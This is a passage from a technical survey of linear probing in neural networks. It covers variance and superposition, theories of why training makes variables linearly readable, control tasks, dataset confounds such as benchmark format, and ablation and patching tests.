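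Properties of small objects may also be harder to decode because small objects change few pixels and so account for little variance in a layer of random features. Results from an earlier dataset by the same researchers, in which each picture shows one cartoon face, fit this idea. Probes on untrained DINOv3 recovered the face's position, radius and skin colour with an $R^2$ above 0.85, but $R^2$ was at most 0.23 for eye colour and for the shape and placement of the eyes and mouth. Pretraining raised the $R^2$ for these small features to between 0.67 and 0.99. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by measuring how much variance each feature accounts for separately.

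Pretraining also increased the positions' share of the variance. In the summary vector, reverse predictivity for all twelve coordinates together rose from 0.02 to 0.19, or from 4% to 31% of the ceiling, and spectral concentration rose from 0.03 to 0.26. Probes on the pretrained network transferred better from one visual style to the other.

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds structure aligned with the variables, but that the variables are still far from dominating the network. The second claim is well supported, but the first needs a comparison with the input pictures. Probes on the raw pixels, at a resolution of 32 × 32, recovered the positions with an $R^2$ of 0.995. The positions also reached 42% of the ceiling in the pixels, more than in the pretrained summary vector. Pretraining therefore improved on random weights but not on the input, and part of its effect may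 have been to preserve information that random layers scramble.

### More readable with less variance

If a variable's share of the variance determined its score, the two should rise and fall together. Across three sizes of DINOv3, they move in opposite directions:

| Model | Activations | Probe $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
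| Base | 768 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Large | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Larger models can represent more about a picture besides the positions, which lowers the positions' share of the variance without making them harder to read. The probe needs enough signal relative to the noise and to the penalty, and neither ratio depends on unrelated variance in other directions. With few examples, though, that variance does matter because it raises $\kappa$.

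The mismatch is even sharper for simple pictures. On dSprites, a dataset of single white shapes on a black background, probes for the factors that generated the pictures had an $R^2$ of 0.42 on pretrained DINOv3 and 0.16 on untrained networks. Reverse predictivity was 0.09 for the pretrained network and 0.61 for the untrained ones. The untrained networks' activations varied along only about two directions, and much of that variation was linear in the factors. On 3D Shapes, which shows a simple object in a coloured room, the probe scores tied at 0.96, while reverse predictivity was 0.11 for the pretrained network and 0.67 for the untrained ones. For two of the six pairs of network and dataset, recoding the factors changed which network had the higher reverse predictivity.

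Two variables in the same layer can also have equally good scores but very different shares of the variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four inputs is odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for substantially more of the variance in the layer just before the output.

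### Rare variables and superposition

Variance also understates the effect of variables that are rarely active. Suppose the activation along a direction is 1 if a picture contains a zebra and 0 otherwise. The variance along that direction is 0.25 if half of the pictures contain zebras but about 0.01 if 1% do, even though a zebra changes the activations by the same amount in both cases.

With a penalty of 0.1 per example, a ridge probe shrinks the rare signal to 9% of its size. The probe's output is about 0.01 without a zebra and 0.10 with one. A researcher who counts outputs above 0.5 as "yes" would get 99% accuracy, the same as always guessing "no", and might conclude that the layer lacks the variable. But the outputs separate the two classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, so lowering the threshold would be enough to detect every zebra.

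Superposition can also lower a linear probe's score, even without a penalty. A layer in superposition represents more variables than it has activations, so their directions can't all be at right angles. For example, if two activations represent three independent, equally common yes-or-no variables with directions 120° apart, the best linear probe for each variable has an $R^2$ of 2/3. In general, if a layer with $d$ activations is a linear function of $N$ independent variables, the $R^2$ values of the best linear probes add up to at most $d$. With 1,000 variables in 100 activations, the average $R^2$ can't exceed 0.1.

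If the variables are rarely active at the same time, a decoder can do much better than this suggests. In the example with three directions, the dot product of the activations with a variable's own direction is at least 0.5 if the variable is active alone or with one other, and at most 0 if it is inactive. A threshold between these values classifies every case correctly except when all three variables are active, because their directions then cancel and the activations are the same as when none are active.

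The layer here is a linear function of the variables, but a linear regression does not fully recover them. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore conclude that a good probe score is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. They also warn that their variance-based measures understate variables that are rare, superposed, or represented along a curve. To find the rare or superposed ones, they suggest using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many rarely active features.

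### Rank and answer location

Some researchers summarise how a layer's variance is distributed without reference to any variable. One such summary is effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. Let $p_k$ be the $k$-th singular value of the matrix of vectors, divided by the sum of all singular values. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

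Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.4.

*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) compared effective rank with probe accuracy in 21 language models. Transformers use attention, which lets each word draw directly on all earlier ones, while state-space models compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. Hybrids combine the two. In one test, the model was given a list of 35 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. A linear probe on the last word's vector then had to identify which of 11 possible positions in the list the requested pair occupied.

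The clearest comparison is between two models with 2.7 billion parameters and the same training data. Mamba2 is a pure state-space model, and Mamba2Attn adds attention in 6 of its 64 layers. At the final layer, Mamba2's effective rank had fallen to 10.0% of its peak and its probe was 55.1% accurate, while Mamba2Attn's rank had fallen to 11.7% and its probe was 90.8% accurate (chance was 9.1%). When the models instead had to find the document that answered a question, Mamba2Attn kept less of its peak rank than Mamba2 (42.8% compared with 50.2%), but its probe was still more accurate (39.4% compared with 30.0%).

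These results show that a layer can lose most of its spread and still keep a variable readable. They are weaker evidence on whether the variable's own variance matters, because effective rank doesn't measure it. A probe for 11 positions needs at most 10 directions along which the last word's vector differs between prompts. Hoang and colleagues computed effective rank from all the word vectors within a single text, so effective rank could stay low even if those 10 directions separated the positions perfectly.

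## Why training makes some variables easier to read

A linear probe reads a variable easily if the variable moves the activations along one consistent direction, and far enough to stand out from the noise. This depends on the weights learned in training. Weight decay raised the variables' share of the variance in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, but it isn't specific to any variable, so it can't explain why one is easier to read than another. Researchers have looked for the reason in the loss, the architecture and the training data.

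### Commonness times usefulness

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, a 2026 conference paper, directly addresses which variables become easier to read. It assumes that a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) draws on a fixed dictionary of interactions, which are combinations of input features, and must pass them through a bottleneck with too few dimensions for all of them. Under cross-entropy loss, the network then tends to keep the interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction, and to represent them in a form that a linear probe can read. In the simplest case, where the interactions are orthogonal, the product of commonness and usefulness determines which ones it keeps.

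A simplified version with squared error shows why the two multiply. Let the correct output be a sum of uncorrelated interactions $\varphi_i$, each multiplied by its own output vector $b_i$, with all the output vectors at right angles. If the layer drops interaction $i$, the expected squared error rises by

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varphi_i)\,\lVert b_i\rVert^2.$$

The variance measures commonness, since an interaction that almost never occurs has little variance. The squared length of $b_i$ measures how much the interaction changes the output when it does occur. Here are four invented interactions:

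| Interaction | Commonness | Usefulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.05 |

If the layer has room for two interactions, the error is lowest when it keeps A and B. A and C are the most common, and B and D are the most useful, so neither frequency nor usefulness alone identifies the best pair.

Real interactions are usually correlated, in which case the layer may not keep any of them individually. Suppose two interactions have a correlation of 0.9 and are equally common and useful, but the layer has room for only one direction. The best choice is their sum. A linear probe recovers either interaction from the sum with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and their difference with an $R^2$ of 0. For such cases, *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* describes what the layer keeps as a subspace of the whitened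 interactions instead of a list of named features. Whitening changes the coordinates so that the interactions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The subspace stays the same if a researcher describes the data by the sum and the difference instead of the two original interactions. A good probe score for a named feature therefore doesn't show that the layer represents that feature separately.

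The paper tests its predictions on synthetic data, transformers trained for the purpose, and pretrained language models. In all three, the predicted directions are the most linearly readable. In the controlled settings, adding these directions to the activations also changed the networks' behaviour most effectively and selectively. The evidence from the pretrained models is only correlational, because their training had finished before the test.

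The bottleneck is the most questionable assumption. A layer with room for every interaction doesn't have to drop any, and superposition can make room for more. The fixed dictionary also leaves out how hard interactions are to learn.

### Growth during training

A similar product appears without a hard limit on what the layer can hold. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training of a two-layer linear network exactly. They used objects with two yes-or-no properties, shape and colour, and followed the strength $\lambda$ of each variable in the hidden layer:

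$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda\,\lambda_x\lambda_y}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_x$ is the variable's strength in the inputs and $\lambda_y$ is its strength in the targets the network learns to output. The constant $\gamma$ is larger when the penalty on the readout's weights is weaker. A variable absent from either the inputs or the targets doesn't grow.

While $\lambda$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda_x\lambda_y$. Later the growth slows, and $\lambda$ ends up proportional to the square root of $\lambda_x\lambda_y$. If the product is four times as large for one variable as for another, that variable's $\lambda$ starts growing at four times the exponential rate but ends up only twice as large. The gap between variables can therefore be much wider early in training than at the end.

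The strengths also determine whether a variable keeps one direction in different contexts. Yang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the direction that separates squares from circles among red objects and the same direction among blue ones. Only the XOR of shape and colour can pull the two apart. With $\nu$ for the strength of the XOR divided by the strength of shape, the similarity is

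$$\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu \to \sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y},$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the same ratio in the inputs and the targets. If the XOR is a quarter as strong as shape in the inputs and 4% as strong in the targets, $\nu$ approaches 0.1 and the similarity 0.82. If the targets are simply the shape and the colour, $\nu_y$ is zero and the two directions become parallel.

The equations assume that the readout is always optimal for the current hidden layer and that the data are symmetrical in shape and colour. But they allow for what Yang and colleagues saw in a convolutional network trained on pictures of 3D shapes, where the similarity did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1. In networks with ReLU, the similarity depended more on the inputs and less on the targets, so usefulness may matter less in those networks than the linear equations imply. Yang and colleagues also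 proved that ReLU makes the directions less parallel than they were just before it. When they removed nonlinearities from DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, linear probes generalised better, which is causal evidence that a variable's readability depends on whether the activations are recorded before or after the nonlinear step.

### Proofs that every concept becomes linear

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, reached a stronger conclusion from the same kind of loss. In their model, a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or male, determines the next token, and the text so far fixes some of the concepts and leaves others open. The network computes a vector $f(x)$ for the text and has a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token. The token's probability is proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. Their argument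 runs as follows:

1. The logarithm of the odds of "king" against "queen" is $f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big)$, because the softmax denominator cancels.
2. Suppose that in every text that leaves the sex open, these odds are the same as the odds of "man" against "woman". This holds if the concepts are independent and the network has learned the correct probabilities.
3. The two difference vectors then have the same dot product with $f(x)$ for every such text.
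4. They can therefore differ only in directions that none of these texts' vectors contain. Apart from those directions, they are parallel.

Concepts in real text are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument based on gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to lower the loss. If a text rules out one value of a concept, the network lowers its loss by making the odds against that value ever more extreme. If the text vectors are held fixed, gradient descent then turns all the difference vectors for that concept towards the same direction. In simulations, linear representations emerged even when the dependencies between concepts were randomly generated.

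This theory makes every concept linear, so it predicts that all concepts are equally easy to decode. It could explain why a combination of concepts is harder to decode than the concepts themselves, but not why one concept is harder to decode than another. The argument about odds also concerns the vectors for the output tokens, while a probe reads the activations. Jiang and colleagues further found that gradient descent tends to align the two kinds of vector, but Lee and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the last layer.

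Identifiability results also imply that a linear probe can decode some sets of variables equally well. These results prove that a network trained on a certain kind of data must recover the factors that generated the data, up to some permitted transformation. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, this transformation is provably linear under certain assumptions about the data. If the activations are $h = Az$, where $z$ is the list of factors and $A$ is a matrix that loses none of them, a linear probe can undo $A$ and recover each factor with an $R^2$ of 1. Noise, a regularization penalty or too few examples could still make some factors easier to decode than others, because $A$ may stretch one factor and shrink another.

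The disagreement with Yang and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They also get parallel directions if the targets are the concepts themselves. If both the inputs and the targets contain the XOR, the directions they get are imperfectly parallel.

### Several tasks that share a variable

Training can make a position linearly readable even if the network never has to report it. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained networks to decide, for each of several lines, whether a hidden point lay on a given side. The networks received a series of noisy measurements of the point, scrambled by a fixed random network.

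Their theorem says that the position becomes readable because a well-calibrated answer reveals a distance. Suppose the remaining uncertainty about the position has a standard deviation of 0.1. A network that is 84% sure the point lies to the right of a line must have an estimate about 0.1 to the right of it, and one that is 97.7% sure must have an estimate about 0.2 to the right. Distances from two lines that aren't parallel are enough to locate a point in a plane. In general, if $\mu$ is the best estimate of the point after $t$ measurements with noise $\sigma$, then

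$$c_i\cdot\mu = b_i + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat y_i),$$

where $c_i$ and $b_i$ describe the line, $\hat y_i$ is the network's probability for that question, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The network computes each $\hat y_i$ by applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to a linear readout of its activations. The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as $\Phi$, so $\Phi^{-1}$ nearly cancels it. Each distance is therefore almost a linear function of the activations, and so is the position.

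The argument requires at least as many independent questions as the point has dimensions. It also requires noise. Without noise, the correct answer is 0% or 100% at any distance from the line, so the point's distance can't be recovered from the probabilities.

To test the theorem, Vafidis and colleagues used recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. Linear probes on the final state recovered points in the plane with a median $r^2$ of 0.97. When the probes were trained on three quarters of the plane and tested on the remaining quarter, the median was still 0.96. Increasing the number of questions improved the ordinary scores and narrowed the gap between the two tests. Because the researchers set the number of questions themselves, these results are causal evidence that it affects how well linear probes can recover the points.

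In this theory, the coordinates that many tasks share are the easiest to read. A nonlinear function of them, such as the distance from the centre of the plane, is harder for a linear probe to read, although the layer determines it equally well. A coordinate that none of the tasks depends on may not be readable.

### What a linear readout requires

The sigmoid argument works only because the network's readout is linear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes linear readout the main explanation for transformers. A transformer's final scores are a linear function of its last layer, and each attention head outputs a linear function of the vectors it attends to. The paper calls a feature communicable if such a linear interface can recover it in every context, and proves that the relevant information must then lie in the same subspace in every context.

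The proof follows almost directly from the definition. If a fixed set of weights recovers a feature from the activations, a linear probe with the same weights does too. The theorem doesn't determine which features become communicable, so ranking them requires further information about what the network reads out.

It also explains less about middle layers than about the last one. In the Othello network, for example, the colour of a disc is the product of who owns it and whose turn it is. An attention head could pass on both quantities linearly, and later nonlinear processing could multiply them. A linear probe for colour would then fail at every step before the multiplication, even though the information about colour was passed on linearly.

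Saurez and colleagues' experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear readout with an MLP. The network solved about 95% of the validation problems, while a linear probe on the same activations got the answer right about 20% of the time. In some runs with different random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded.

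Training on a prediction task with cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a linear representation if the readout is nonlinear. Saurez and colleagues present this as an alternative to Jiang and colleagues' explanation, but the two results are compatible because Jiang and colleagues' theorem already assumes a linear readout. In the experiment, the MLP readout led to either outcome depending on the random seed, so the type of readout alone doesn't determine whether the representation is linear.

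### Variables with no immediate use

Networks often represent variables that don't help with the next prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace this to three kinds of training signal. For a vector at one position in a text, they are:

- Direct learning, in which the error on the very next token changes the weights that produced the vector.
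- Pre-caching, in which later positions use the vector through attention, so their errors change those weights too.
- Circuit sharing, in which the network learns to compute a variable where it is useful and then computes it everywhere, because all positions use the same weights.

Rofin and colleagues tested this by blocking the signals. In one task, a sequence began with random tokens and continued with whichever token had been most common in the random part. Probes on normally trained networks could decode the most common token so far during the random part, even though it doesn't help to predict the next token there. The probes did substantially worse when the researchers blocked pre-caching and gave the two parts of the sequence separate weights.

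They then trained a network on Othello games and compared squares within each layer. They counted a square as useful at a given moment if its contents affected which moves were legal. Linear probes were better at decoding the useful squares in every layer, and the gap widened with depth. To find out why, the researchers repeated the training run and calculated how far each signal pushed the representation of a square towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units:

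| Training signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-caching | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
| All together | 12.1 to 19.1 | 4.4 to 10.1 |

The useless squares got no detectable direct signal, which fits their lower probe scores, but the other two signals were enough to make them partly readable. This is some of the best evidence that usefulness affects the ranking, because the probes, the layer and the type of variable are the same for both groups. It is weaker evidence than the blocking experiment, because useful and useless squares may differ in other ways, such as how recently their discs were flipped.

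Direct learning seems to be enough for ordinary grammar. Rofin and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories, with and without pre-caching. The models trained without pre-caching predicted text much worse, with a loss of 3.29 compared with 2.53, but probes decoded parts of speech and grammatical dependencies about equally well from both.

A variable may also become readable because the architecture makes it easy to compute. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained networks to predict the next step of a walker that moves randomly on a grid but has to reach a set endpoint after 20 steps. Some walkers had one possible endpoint, others had two, and others had to avoid obstacles. The best prediction depends on the walker's position and the number of steps taken.

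In the transformers, the first attention head averaged the vectors for all the moves so far. The vectors for left and right pointed in opposite directions, and so did those for up and down, so the average was a linear function of the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. The MLP that follows attention in each transformer layer then turned these coordinates into probabilities for the next move. Across 36 transformers, the paper reports these held-out $R^2$ values for the coordinates and the logarithm of the number of steps:

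| Walker | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| One endpoint | 0.93–0.99 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Two endpoints | 0.96–0.99 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Obstacles | 0.84–0.97 | 0.08–0.75 |

The paper describes these scores as showing how well the features can be linearly recovered from the activations. But the scores appear to come from fits to averaged activations, which, according to the methods section, predict the activations from the features. If so, the drop after the MLP means that position and time explain less of the variation in the layer's activations, and a probe might still read them well. Separate probes that clearly decode features from the activations could read position and time after attention. After attention, they could not cleanly read the quantities that determine the next-step probabilities, but after the MLP they could read them almost perfectly.

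Usefulness for predicting the next step can't fully explain why the transformers kept the walker's position. The obstacles were placed so that the walker had the same next-step probabilities at three points, but the activations after attention still distinguished those points. A likely reason is that the network needs the coordinates elsewhere on the grid and uses the same circuit to compute them everywhere.

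The researchers also trained 60 RNNs on the same walks. These predicted about as well as the transformers, except for some of the smallest RNNs on the obstacle walks. Linear probes could decode position and time from the RNNs too, but the two variables explained only 48–79% of the variance in their states, compared with 86–99% in the transformers after attention. Since the data and the loss were the same, the difference must come from the architecture, although the experiment doesn't show which part.

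### Frequency and order of learning

If frequency matters, variables that appear more often in the training data should be easier to read. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined this for factual relations in two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the study found linear representations for relations whose two sides often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for relations whose two sides rarely occur together, such as companies and their chief executives.

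The comparison between relations is correlational, and the relations differ in more than frequency. A country usually keeps its capital for generations, while companies replace their chief executives every few years, so the training text contains more conflicting statements about executives. A model may also have learned fewer of the executives, in which case part of the difference is due to missing information. Adding text about some of the rare pairs to the training data would separate the effect of frequency from these other causes.

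*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* reports experiments on small networks that varied how common features were. Common features took up more of a layer's variance than rare ones, just as the easy feature took up more than the hard one. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), attributes much of these differences to the order of learning, since a network usually learns easy and common features first.

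When the researchers reversed the order by training the network on the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed but did not disappear. The follow-up offers a possible reason for the remaining gap. The natural ways to represent a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, while a nonlinear feature can have several representations that are not. For example, a network that computes whether the sum of four inputs is odd could first combine inputs 1 and 2, or inputs 1 and 3, which would produce different intermediate variables.

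The order in which a network learns variables therefore predicts how they rank by variance. Variance affects probe scores mainly when the probe has few training examples or a strong regularization penalty, or when the activations are noisy.

### Conflicting predictions

The clearest conflict is over equally useful variables. The commonness-times-usefulness law gives an easy and a hard feature the same rank if they are equally common and matter equally to the output, but the easy one took up more variance. The law could still be right about which interactions pass through a bottleneck, because its fixed dictionary assumes that the network can already compute them all. Yang and colleagues' equation fits this result better, because the value of a single input is strong in the inputs, while whether a sum of four inputs is odd has no linear trace in them. But a linear network could never learn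 the hard feature, so the equation can't predict the size of the gap in a network that does.

Another difficulty is that probes can decode some variables that have no obvious use in predicting text. For example, Marks could decode the XOR of a speaker's name and the word "not" from LLaMA-2-13B. If readability depended strictly on usefulness, this XOR would be among the least readable variables. It could be a side effect of untidy computation or circuit sharing, but that explanation predicts little unless it specifies which side effects to expect.

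The proofs of linearity don't resolve these conflicts, because they mostly concern layers that feed directly into a linear readout, while researchers often probe layers far from the output. Lee and colleagues conclude that no one has yet explained why a feature is linear in some models and layers but not in others. Their survey lists many linear features in language models, such as the latitude and longitude of places. It also lists nonlinear features, such as numbers arranged in a spiral and token positions, which one type of RNN stores in concentric shells.

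An experiment could test several of the proposals at once by training networks on synthetic data in which a variable's commonness, usefulness and degree in the inputs vary independently. If the commonness-times-usefulness law is right, changing the degree should not change the ranking after the bottleneck, as long as the network learns every variable. If learning order matters more, high-degree variables should rank lower in noisy or small-sample tests, and training the network on them first should raise their rank.

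## High scores that come from the dataset, and variables the network does not use

Someone reading a ranking of probe scores can mistakenly attribute a score to the layer when it comes from the probe or the dataset. They can also wrongly assume that the highest-scoring variables matter most to the network.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough weights can memorise the label for each word. If "river" is a noun in all its training sentences, the probe only has to identify the word from the activations to label it correctly again, and its high score can be mistaken for evidence that the layer encodes grammar. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't expose this, because they mostly contain the same words.

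Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tags, it works as follows:

1. Give every distinct word a random tag, drawn so that each tag is about as common as in the real data.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
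4. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A probe can only memorise these tags, which Voita and Titov later borrowed for their test of description length. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
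| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost equally well on the real tags, but the large MLP could have got most of its score by memorising. A smaller hidden layer, fewer training examples or the right amount of weight decay made the MLPs more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably do so.

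Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both kinds of tag.

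Selectivity is harder to use for ranking targets within one layer. Hewitt and Liang's other target was the word that each word depends on in the grammatical tree. Its control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7, compared with 4.5 for part of speech. Part of that gap may arise because the probe has to memorise one of three rules for each word in this control task, but one of 45 tags in the part-of-speech control.

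Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag and guess for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts a language model for the tag instead of training a separate decoder. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a layer can't contain information about random labels. Each random tag is determined by the word, and the layer usually encodes the word, so it usually contains information about the tag too.

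A control can test for a suspected shortcut only if its labels preserve that shortcut. Liang and colleagues shuffled the labels of their shape relations across all examples and got selectivities of 0.558–0.597. Subtracting the chance score of 0.125 would have given about the same result, because a probe can't learn anything from shuffled labels that carries over to new examples. The control therefore rules out a fault in the test procedure but not a shortcut in the data.

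*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activation vectors from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predict whether patching will succeed, meaning whether the model recovers when one of these vectors replaces its own. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control gives all vectors at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between vectors and labels. All 50 probes examined at the main layers beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position alone does not explain their scores.

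### When the classes come from different datasets

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the language model Qwen3-14B has different representations for deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations). The 250 questions for each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, as is common in such research: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. Linear probes were near chance in early layers and reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40, where the three types also formed cleanly separated clusters.

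Sahoo and colleagues then looked for a cause other than reasoning:

1. They trained a probe to name the source benchmark. It also reached 100%, as it had to, because the labels are the same under another name.
2. They trained a classifier on the number of answer options alone, which is two in αNLI and four in the other benchmarks. They report an accuracy of 33.3%. That looks like an error, since recognising every two-option question and guessing between the other two types would give 66.7%.
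3. They left out αNLI. The probe still separated the other two benchmarks almost perfectly, so the number of options was not the only difference it could use. Vocabulary, topic and style differ too.
4. They predicted the activations from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, subtracted the predictions and trained the probe again on what remained. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, and chance is 33.3%.

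They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation. The last step can't show this, because each type of reasoning has its own benchmark in these data. Subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts gives all three classes nearly the same average activations, so a linear probe can no longer separate them. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the network had a direction for deduction itself. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy isn't evidence about reasoning, since any difference between the benchmarks would produce it.

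Two other tests are more informative, though neither is decisive. Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and 42.5% of the answers matched the intended type, slightly above chance. They also pushed the activations from one type's average towards another's while the model was answering. The reported p-value of 0.286 means that 5 of 20 random directions had at least as large an effect as this push.

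Researchers can separate format from reasoning only if the two vary independently. They could use several benchmarks for each type of reasoning, train the probe on some and test it on the others. A probe that had learned the format of particular benchmarks would fail this test.

### Scores borrowed from related variables

A dataset with a single format can still inflate a score if the target is correlated with another variable that the layer represents. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this effect on artificial sentences whose hidden variables they knew exactly. Each sentence starts as one of 32 possible symbols. In each round, the generator replaces every symbol with a pair chosen at random from that symbol's fixed list of eight. After five rounds, the sentence has 32 symbols. No pair appears on two symbols' lists, so a parent's two children together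 always reveal it, while one child only narrows down the possibilities.

Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in such sentences. They found that linear probes recover a parent with an $R^2$ of 11–23% wherever the layer encodes its children. The layer doesn't need to represent the parent separately for the probe to get this score. A rough calculation from the rules gives about 12% if the probe uses one child and about 24% if it adds up the information from each child, close to the range they report. In a probing hierarchy, such a parent would rank above an unrelated variable that the layer represents weakly but separately.

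They address this by predicting the activations from the variables, as Kutluozen and colleagues do with reverse predictivity. The regression includes all 63 symbols in the tree at once, and each symbol's code is the part of the prediction that comes from that symbol. If the activations depend only on the first child, the parent's code is exactly zero, because the parent adds nothing once the regression accounts for the child. This works only if the researcher can list the relevant variables, which is easy for an artificial grammar and hard for English.

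A probe can easily decode a variable that the network encodes only weakly. One variable three levels above the sentence accounted for less than 10% of the third layer's variance, but a probe could decode it perfectly. A probe score of 20% is suspicious when it is for a parent variable that the network does not encode.

A dataset can also produce a high score by having too few distinct inputs. In the same sentences, there are only 32 possible inputs at the first position and 256 after two positions, while the layer has 768 activations. Even an untrained layer will normally map so few inputs to linearly independent vectors, and a linear probe can then assign them any labels. Held-out data don't help, because they repeat the same inputs. The remedy is to use far more distinct inputs than activations and to compare the score with the random-initialisation baseline.

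The Sudoku network is an example of correlated targets outside an artificial grammar. Its probes for repeated digits in the row, the column and the box had almost the same accuracy, and Rodrigues and Kang found that they also used almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Probes for the same target trained from different random seeds were less similar, at about 0.71. The three entries in the ranking therefore probably reflect one general signal that some rule is broken. A researcher could check this by testing the row probe on cells whose digit repeats only in the column or the box. If the probe predicts a row violation there, it is not specific to rows.

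### Erasing directions and replacing states

Even when a high score doesn't come from the dataset, it shows only that a probe can use the variable, not that the network does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that neuroscientists met this problem first. A decoder can read an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Hu and colleagues also cite two 2021 studies of artificial networks. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues found that a property's probe accuracy doesn't necessarily indicate how important the property is to the model's behaviour.

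The usual test of importance is an ablation. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each activation vector $z$ with

$$z - (z \cdot w)\,w,$$

which removes everything along that direction, and lets the network carry on. Because deleting any direction may do some harm, the comparison is with random directions. This is the test in which Rodrigues and Kang's probe directions mattered no more than random ones.

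Interventions on whole states had much larger effects. Rodrigues and Kang either set a state to zero at one step or replaced it with the state from a different puzzle, which is a form of patching. The table gives the change in percentage points, in correct cells for Sudoku and in valid paths for the maze:

| Intervention | Sudoku, high-level | Sudoku, low-level | Maze, high-level | Maze, low-level |
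|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at the last step | −26.0 | Less than 1 | −38.5 | At most −4.5 |
| Replace at step 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Replace at the last step | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |
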